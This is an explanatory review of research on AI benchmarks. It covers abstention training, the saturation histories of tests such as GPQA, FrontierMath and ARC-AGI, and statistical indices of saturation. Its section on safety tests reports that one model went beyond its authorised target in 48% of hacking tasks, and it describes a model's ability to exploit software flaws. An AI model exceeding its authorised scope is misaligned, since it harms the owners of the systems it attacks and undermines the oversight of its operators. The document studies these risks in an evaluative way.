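Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested whether a different scoring rule changes models' behaviour by using the rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the ones that earn the most reward more likely. They trained two small models, Granite with two billion parameters and Qwen with four billion, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance examinations. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward, *a*, that varied between runs. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2.

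| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row fits the theory closely. Each question has four substantive options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Abstaining could not raise the expected score in this row, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward for it rose. Before training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of the questions right and 32.5% wrong. At the highest reward, it got only 10% wrong, and was right on 82% of the questions it chose to answer. But its overall accuracy was almost 20 points lower, so the more cautious version would score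 much worse on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

Refusing every question made some sense for Granite, because it was right less than half the time. Answering them all would have lost points, while refusing them all earned 0.3 per question. It could have scored slightly higher by answering only the questions it attempted when abstaining earned nothing. It attempted about a fifth of the questions under that rule and got 71% of them right, which suggests that it had some idea which ones it knew. These figures come from a test set of about 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten percentage points mean little.

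Rewards alone did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. It had hardly ever said "I don't know" before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. Its accuracy still rose from about 50% to 66%, and errors fell by the same amount, a small example of capability and reliability improving together (negative k). To make the model abstain, Jha and colleagues first had to train it on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know".

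*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with mixed results. In their earlier runs, the researchers trained three models with either right-or-wrong rewards or rewards that penalised errors, and tested each on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. When the score penalised errors, the models trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons. This is partly expected, since the test used the same kind of rule as their training, but it confirms that the training rule affects how readily a model guesses. In five of the six cases, however, even the model trained with penalties scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

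Their main experiments used Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Stating the required confidence in the prompt did little on its own. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, the untrained model still answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions on average and got 43% of those answers wrong. Several changes to the reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results. One difficulty is that training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If the model answers every time instead of abstaining, raising the stated threshold lowers all the rewards equally and the model learns nothing from it, much as in Granite's mathematics runs.

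Training a separate component to decide which answers to release, while leaving the answering model unchanged, worked better. On TriviaQA, this selector released more answers than a filter based on the model's own confidence (31% against 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23%). On NQ-Open, which it had not been trained on, it still scored below a system that always abstained. Knowing when to answer is therefore partly a skill that a model or its developer has to acquire, and a better incentive does not automatically produce it.

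Models may already contain some of the information needed to recognise when not to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found internal signals in ten small models that helped to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

### Would developers reduce errors anyway?

These experiments show what happens when researchers choose the training reward, but not that public benchmarks determine the rewards companies choose. A developer may train against errors because its customers complain about them, whatever the leaderboards reward. The term v in the worked example represents this incentive, and if it is large enough, the developer puts plenty of effort into reliability even though benchmarks don't reward it.

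The SimpleQA comparison supports this objection, because any pressure to score well on accuracy did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model that abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy than its predecessor. OpenAI also states that errors are worse than abstentions, and cites its published guidelines for model behaviour in support.

Companies also seem to differ in how they balance guessing against declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has an index that subtracts points for wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The blog Live in the Future quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, although the three were within three points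 of each other on Artificial Analysis's general index. These figures are second-hand and need some caution, but if they are right, models that compete on much the same benchmarks can differ greatly in how readily they guess, which is hard to explain by the benchmarks alone.

Kalai and colleagues reply that efforts to reduce hallucination have to compete with every other score. In the journal version, they argue that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, as they choose data, architectures and algorithms, and that a method which lowers accuracy is harder to adopt even if it works. A few tests that penalise errors can't offset this if most others reward guessing. This is a plausible account of how caution puts developers at a disadvantage, though some could still choose to accept it. Kalai and colleagues do not estimate how large the disadvantage is relative to what cautious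 developers gain from customers.

Developers also use right-or-wrong rewards in training because a program can compute them easily. They might do so even if no leaderboard existed, in which case changing the leaderboards would not change the training reward. If public scores are the main cause, developers should start to train for abstention once the major benchmarks penalise errors. If convenience is the main cause, they will do so only when they find a training method that teaches models to abstain without making them refuse too much.

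## Case histories: how fast well-known benchmarks were saturated

Academic researchers released GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, in April 2018. One of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The best system scored about 70 at first, but by June 2019 a model had passed the human baseline of 87.1. By then the researchers had released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Models passed its human baseline of 89.8 in January 2021, 20 months after the benchmark's release.

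MMLU was released in September 2020, with four-option questions in 57 subjects from law to school physics. GPT-3 scored 44%, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. By 2024 the leading models were clustered around 90%, which left little room for improvement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6% of the questions contained errors.

The dates for GLUE and SuperGLUE mark when models outscored people, which is different from saturation. Researchers were already moving on to harder tests by then.

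### Exams written by experts

GPQA, released in November 2023, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields got only about a third of them right, even with web access. GPT-4 scored 39%. Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research institute Epoch AI, argued on its podcast that GPQA wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised GPQA scores sharply when they arrived in late 2024, but they saturated only some mathematics tests of the time, not GPQA. Burnham attributes GPQA's slower saturation to the effort that went into it. Its makers paid experts to try out one another's questions.

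*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists GPQA Diamond scores for six models from three companies, ranging from 92.6% to 96.0%. The test has 198 questions, so the margin of error on the 3.4-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 4.6 points if the results are independent. Even those two models are therefore hard to tell apart on this test.

Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025 with questions from about a thousand contributors in over a hundred subjects. No model reached 10% at launch, partly because the organisers had kept only questions that the leading models got wrong. The best score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models in that table used tools, unlike those tested at launch, so the rise reflects both better models and the use of tools.

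Comparisons within the table are fairer, and the exam still distinguishes between these models. GPT-6 Astra leads on GPQA but scores 57.2% on the exam, almost eight points behind Fable 5.1. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error for such a gap is about 2.7 points.

The exam's noise ceiling is uncertain, however. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, reported in July 2025 that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up just under a fifth of the exam, so errors at that rate would lower the ceiling by around five points even if all the other official answers were correct. Tools could make this worse, because a model that looks up the published research may be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

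### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of its problems, while the best models scored over 90% on the older mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Professional mathematicians write the problems, and the answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check. Epoch completed Tier 4, a set of 50 especially hard problems, on 30 June 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

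The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 that July. GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The test changed in between. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading program and one in the wording, and adjusted several models' scores (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). On 12 June 2026 it released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the whole collection (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

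Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 were faulty. If correct solutions to those 19 earned no points, the noise ceiling (the score a flawless solver would get) was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was well over half of that. This is the worst case, since a faulty problem can still have the right answer in its key. Even so, fixing the problems probably accounts for part of the rise from 38% to 97.6%. According to Epoch's summary of the audit in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. A benchmark with a flawed key can apparently still be used to rank models while they are far from the ceiling, because they all lose much the same points.

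Another reason for suspicion is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, with solutions. If its models had benefited from this, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Epoch found the reverse for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few problems it couldn't rule out a modest advantage, but it gives no sign of a large one. Epoch does not give the same split for Astra in these accounts of its results, but Astra's near-perfect score on the corrected set means the two groups could not have differed much.

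Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that remain private. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 both score 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 scores 73.2%. Astra's four-problem lead over the two Fable models is within the margin of error, but its lead over Opus 5 is not. Tier 4 can therefore still show that a model is some way behind Astra, but it cannot measure how much better than Astra a model is.

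*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes Epoch's newer mathematics test, which has no answer key. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Solutions can't leak until somebody finds them. But nobody knows the highest achievable score, so if scores stall at 30%, the cause might be the models' limits or just the difficulty of the remaining 48 conjectures.

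### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to be hard to prepare for. The researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, and the tasks used for scoring are private. People find the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly contest based on the benchmark, gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who took the private test.

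Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public practice set. The rules allowed this, since the set exists for training, but it shows that keeping test tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on the same kind of task.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. Each task had been solved by at least two members of the public, while the best AI systems scored in single digits. That year's contest drew 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0%.

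The third version, ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced fixed puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it, and the score depends on both success and how few actions the player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. No leading AI system reached 1% at launch, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, set by GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

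The entries in ARC Prize's *Results* up to 20 November 2026 show that the leading models have little room left to improve. GPT-6.2 scores 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.46%. On ARC-AGI-1, five recent models from three companies are tied at exactly 98.5%, perhaps because they all fail on the same few tasks. The benchmark no longer separates the leading models, but weaker models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

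The leading models may have got better at learning unfamiliar things, or only at ARC. Developers could practise on the public games or build thousands of similar ones, and the scores can't show how much of this they did. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a model might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This counts against mere trial and error and fits a model that works out the rules early, though practice on similar games could also have taught it what kinds of rule to expect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

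### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used the same hidden games but different harnesses, which accounts for the gap.

A game takes many moves, and the harness determines what the model still has in its memory when it makes the next one. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories so that they fit ("compaction"). ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

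| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra at its lowest setting with the adapter beat its best result in the Standard harness by 34 points. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

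OpenAI had been making this complaint since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that he would allow general settings that every customer can use and bar anything made for the benchmark. He conceded that this leaves companies with different settings, and wanted the settings and costs reported clearly.

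Both scores are legitimate. The 99.9% is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with its memory features, while the 62.7% can be compared with other models' results in the Standard harness. It is a mistake to compare scores across harnesses, as OpenAI's announcement did when it listed Astra's 99.9% in a row with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and put the harness in a footnote. TNW admits that its own first report repeated the comparison. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

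### The dates side by side

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at or near launch | Latest best score given here | Time from launch to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | About 70 | Above 87.1 (June 2019) | 14 months to pass the human baseline |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | About 71 | Above 89.8 (January 2021) | 20 months to pass the human baseline |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% | Between six and seven years |
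| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | About 90% (2024) | About four years |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 96.0% (Diamond subset) | About two years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10%, without tools | 65.0%, with tools | Not saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 95.8% | About 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, on the corrected set | 14 months, for the leading model |
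| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 100.00% | About eight months; five and a half for Astra with its adapter |
| MirrorCode | June 2026 | 56% | 56% | Not saturated at launch |

The last column depends on judgement, because few of these tests have a known ceiling and nobody ran the same five systems on all of them. The middle columns also often compare a whole test to a subset, a faulty version to a corrected one, or a model without tools to one with them.

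The shorter lifetimes of newer tests in the table may reflect when those tests were launched, rather than a trend towards faster saturation. The three ARC-AGI versions, which one group built with the same aim, lasted more than six years, 18 months and eight months, but all three were saturated in the same year. If a burst of progress clears several tests at once, the newest will have had the shortest life because it was launched last. Burnham describes the history in much this way, with jumps around GPT-4, then with reasoning models, and then when coding agents began to work reliably. On this reading, a test's lifetime depends on when the next jump comes, so a test launched just after one might last for years.

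These benchmarks are also famous, and famous benchmarks may be saturated sooner because companies put effort into the tests that buyers and journalists watch. An obscure benchmark that no one tries to beat can stay unsolved for a decade without anyone writing about it. The table shows that very hard tests can be saturated within a year or so, but it is not a guide to how long a typical benchmark lasts.

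### When a safety test runs out

Developers also use benchmarks to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. A low score is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A score near the ceiling is much less useful, because the model may be only just capable enough to reach it or far more capable.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's published account of its tests), Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for autonomous AI research, so they could no longer help to rule out the level of ability that would call for stricter safeguards. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen opinions from inside the company that wants to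 release the model are weak evidence, and outsiders can't repeat the survey, although staff who use a model every day may well notice things that a test misses.

OpenAI's tests for hacking ability ran out the same year. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra, without the safeguards of the public version, scored 100%. OpenAI worried that past exposure to these flaws had affected the result, so it built a second set from flaws of the previous three months:

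| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the new set. Either they had benefited from familiar material in the old set or the recent flaws were harder to exploit, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The new set was better at separating the two models. Astra led by 21.5 points on the old set, which was the largest lead it could have had there, but it succeeded seven times as often as the other model on the new set. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

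OpenAI then turned to experts, who found that Astra could break into hardened web browsers through previously unknown flaws. The company rated the model "Critical", a cyber capability threshold in its safety policy. This evidence showed that a danger was present, which is easier than showing that one is absent. One of the new tests, SRE-Bench, may soon be saturated too. Models must work out what a program does without its source code, and Astra already solves 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

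Tests of good behaviour can also saturate, when the measured failure rate reaches zero. When OpenAI gave models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a result of zero doesn't show how rare the behaviour is. By a standard rule of thumb, no failures in *n* independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, which is a lot for a system that carries out millions of tasks. The trials also cover only the situations the testers thought of.

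### Whether harder tests can keep up

Burnham thinks people are too pessimistic about how quickly benchmarks saturate. On Epoch's podcast, the host put to him the pessimists' case that most benchmarks last for months, good ones last a year or two, and some now cost millions of dollars to make. Burnham replied that GPQA had lasted two years. He also argued that saturation isn't a failure, because even a benchmark that models complete on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of their ability with a number.

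He has a point if the test is valid, but such a number doesn't tell a developer whether the next version is more dangerous.

On cost, Burnham suggests comparing spending on benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies, which makes the spending look small. He would also start with a few trial tasks and drop the project if models solve them right away. He argues that somebody can build a benchmark from any task that people want done and that a system fails after half a day of honest effort. The 3% score on FrontierMath Erdős supports his argument.

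MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch AI, is harder to reconcile with his optimism. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). The model gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not open, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the model has never seen. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, funded the project and helped develop it (Rein 2026, *MirrorCode*).

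Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, meant it to be very hard. By the time of the podcast, before the release, models had already finished many of the tasks he wrote early on. METR had hoped for longer tasks to extend its time-horizon measurements, and a reply from METR's side in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* concedes that MirrorCode seems to have been partly saturated during development. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, though the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, a range that shows how rough such estimates are.

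The programs are public, so models may have seen their source code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the result, though Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode was not yet saturated when it launched in June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Adamczewski designed the benchmark so that he could make it harder by choosing bigger programs, and Epoch's regular leaderboard now leaves out the small ones. Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard's scores are not comparable with those in the original paper. Each model gets three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to seven days per attempt.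 One of the largest tasks in the earlier runs took 19 days and cost $2,600. More money can buy more attempts in parallel, but it can't shorten the longest one, and if a benchmark is useful for only eight months, a few weeks of testing takes up a noticeable part of that time.

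## Statistical studies: how common saturation is and what predicts it

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) was the first large attempt to measure how common saturation is. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. The record scores it analyses run from 2008 to mid-2021, so the study describes the field before today's chatbots.

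### The shapes of score histories

Ott and colleagues traced how the record score on each benchmark rose over time, then used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape. They kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. There are more curves than benchmarks because some benchmarks report several measures.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
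|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then nearly flat | 378 | 35% |
| Nearly flat, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The second group is the closest the study comes to counting saturated benchmarks, but reaching the ceiling is only one reason a curve can flatten. It can also flatten because nobody knows how to do better or because researchers have lost interest. Hardly any of these benchmarks had a reliable ceiling, so Ott and colleagues measured progress relative to the best result on record. A curve that levels off at 60% therefore looks much like one that levels off at 99%.

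The third group is a reason not to write off a benchmark just because its scores have stopped improving. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) later rose sharply, and some of the others may have done so after the data ended. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on a given task is hard to predict and comes in bursts.

Most benchmarks never reach saturation. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks studied had results from three or more points in time. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

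Some of this neglect may reflect missing data. To check, Ott and colleagues randomly sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited at least one of a subset of 20 datasets, and found that 14 reported a new record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would report one, and the website had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

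### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied far fewer benchmarks, but ones that matter more to current developers. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and others. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear rules, public documentation and up-to-date leaderboards, and those from the reports had to appear in at least five of them. They also searched highly cited papers and added benchmarks of types that were scarce, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were between one month and nearly ten years old. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, including its size, language and who wrote the questions.

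They then gave each benchmark a saturation index, S, calculated from the best score on its leaderboard, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of items, n:

1. Replace the number of items with a smaller "effective" number, n_eff = √n.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores, SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/n_eff).
3. Divide the gap by that standard error, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
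4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, S = exp(−R²).

If the top five are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, below 0.3 low, below 0.7 moderate, below 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 76%. The effective number of items is √500, about 22.4, which makes the standard error 0.124. R, the gap of 0.04 divided by the standard error, is about a third, and S is 0.90, just inside the "very high" range. Using all 500 items would reduce the standard error to 0.026 and raise R to 1.53, which would move S to 0.10, in the "low" range.

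Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest tests would almost always count as unsaturated. But larger tests do measure averages more precisely. There are good reasons to think the textbook standard error is too small. In Miller's analysis of DROP, for example, accounting for shared reading passages tripled it. Using the square root would increase it much more, by a factor of about ten for a test the size of DROP.

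The paper works through five benchmarks. The last column here recalculates the index with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S, using √n | S, using n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77, high | Below 0.001, very low |
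| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55, moderate | Below 0.001, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22, low | Below 0.001, very low |

The benchmarks stay in the same order, but every one changes category, three of them by two or more. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made this change for all 60 benchmarks. The two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same category. They take the high correlations as a sign that the index is stable, but this is true only for ranking benchmarks by saturation, not for counting how many are saturated.

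### What "nearly half" means

The main result is that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap between the first and fifth models of about 0.6 of the enlarged standard errors. For a test with about 115 items, that happens to match the usual 95% test for a difference between two scores. On larger tests, the index can class a benchmark as saturated even though the usual test would separate the two models. For example, LiveCodeBench is one of the 29 benchmarks classed as saturated, although its gap of 3.9 points is nearly three ordinary standard errors.

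The index also omits half of the definition of saturation, which is closeness to the ceiling. The best score so far serves as the ceiling, so the top model is always at it. For a given gap between scores, the index even falls as they approach 100%, because the standard error shrinks. On a 500-item test, a four-point gap gives an index of 0.93 if the scores are 40% and 36%, and 0.62 if they are 98% and 94%.

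LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked cases, although its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. So "nearly half" is best read as a rough share of popular text benchmarks whose top five models had similar scores, whatever the reason. Anyone choosing between leading models would still want to know which benchmarks these are.

There is separate evidence that rankings are least trustworthy at the top. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how researchers word claims of record performance, examined the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards, covering language, vision, audio and other fields. For every pair of models, Oh checked whether the one with the higher average

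- led by more than a fifth of the variation in that lead across tasks,
- won on more than 60% of the tasks, and
- would keep its lead if someone removed the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most.

In more than half of the comparisons, the higher-scoring model failed at least one check. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models and became rarer as Oh included more models, up to 60. This would be expected if the real differences between models shrink towards the top of the ranking but the noise does not.

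Oh also found that the failure rate on MMLU was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, and concluded that adding tasks doesn't fix the problem. All three checks describe the typical pattern across tasks, and adding tasks of the same kind would probably not change that pattern. But more tasks do make the average more precise. A lead of a fifth of the task-to-task variation is about 1.5 standard errors with 57 tasks and 4 with 400. With a larger benchmark, researchers can therefore establish that a small lead is real, even though it remains small and uneven.

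### Age, size and the six hypotheses

Akhtar and colleagues tested six common beliefs about what makes benchmarks saturate:

| Belief | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also older |
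| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age; synthetic ones were too new to judge |
| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 fixed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | Some rise with age; no clear link with citations after allowing for age |
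| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

The evidence on age is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Of benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, and of those more than five years old, 54.5% were, but the trend was not statistically significant. If each group had contained 20 benchmarks, the margin of error on that 12-point difference would have been about 31 points. The sample may also understate the effect of age, because old benchmarks that companies dropped once they were saturated were less likely to appear in five recent reports.

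The figure for young benchmarks is more striking. If more than four in ten popular tests have bunched scores within two years, saturation is quick as well as common. However, this figure has all the problems of the index it is based on.

In a regression that considered the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues interpret age as a measure of exposure, meaning how much developers have tuned their systems to a test. That may be right, but age also reflects how much models in general have improved since the test was written. A test written to challenge the models of 2019 would be easy for those of 2025 even if no developer had tuned a system to it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the cause.

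The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes n. With scores of 80% and 76%, S is 0.90 for a test of 500 items, 0.72 for 5,000 and 0.35 for 50,000. Larger tests would have lower indices even if the gaps between models were unrelated to test size. The finding can still be right, since larger tests do resolve smaller differences, but the formula made it almost certain that the regression would show this effect. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it has many predictors and was fitted to just 60 benchmarks.

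The result on private tests has attracted attention because it contradicts standard advice. In a slide deck about the paper, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "Myth Busting", but four private benchmarks are too few to show that privacy doesn't help. If half of all benchmarks were saturated and privacy made no difference, all four would be unsaturated by chance one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time. Even that result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

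Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works. The main reason to hide a test is to prevent contamination, and a private test should still saturate once systems master the task. Secrecy works if it makes the scores reflect ability more accurately, which an index calculated from the scores alone can't show.

### Expert questions and larger tests

The claim with the best support in the data is that expert-written tests last longer than crowdsourced ones. It appears without qualification in Akhtar and colleagues' abstract, while the body of the paper says only that expert design "may" help and that age muddies the comparison. Two of the expert-written tests in the sample hardly look resistant. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, and the scores listed for GPQA Diamond give about 0.8. (The paper credits GPQA Diamond with 564 questions. The correct number, 198, would raise the index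 to nearly 0.9.)

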